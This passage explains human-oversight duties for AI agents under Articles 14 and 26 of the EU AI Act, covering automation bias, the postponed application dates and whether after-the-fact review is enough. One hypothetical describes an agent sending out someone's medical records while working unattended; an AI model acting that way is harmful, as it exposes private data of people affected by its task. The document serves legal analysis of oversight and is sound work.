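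Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. They object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

Article 14 places duties on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The provider would therefore be mainly responsible if an agent had no working stop button, while the organisation using it would be mainly responsible if a reviewer was untrained. A guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14's requirements paragraph by paragraph.

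These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

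The retail company's agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. If the company let the agent screen job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply.

### Whether review after the fact is enough

Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each action. Overseers must be able to reverse an output, which they can do only after the system produces it, and to stop the system, which they can do only while it is running. Oversight must also be proportional to the risk, so it is hard to argue that someone must approve a change they can undo in seconds. Baum and colleagues argue that people can meet Article 14 by setting an agent's rules in advance, specifying when it must hand over to a person, and then inspecting its work and revising the rules.

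Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, and a review can't prevent harm that has already happened. If an agent has sent out someone's medical records, reading the log the next day doesn't protect that person. Monitoring and stopping a system also require someone to be available while it runs, so a morning review of an agent that worked unattended all night seems inadequate for high-risk work. Baum and colleagues also consider after-the-fact review too coarse on its own, because some harmful patterns become visible only once the damage is done. They think current agents probably don't meet the conditions they set, and that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. In their view, whether using such an agent anyway would break Article 14 depends on the case.

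Effective oversight seems best read as allowing later review if people can still reverse the result and the organisation has tested that they do so in time. Irreversible actions need a control beforehand. For example, if an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, a recruiter who finds the mistake the next morning can still invite the applicant to an interview. If the recruiter reviews rejections once a month, someone else may already have the job.
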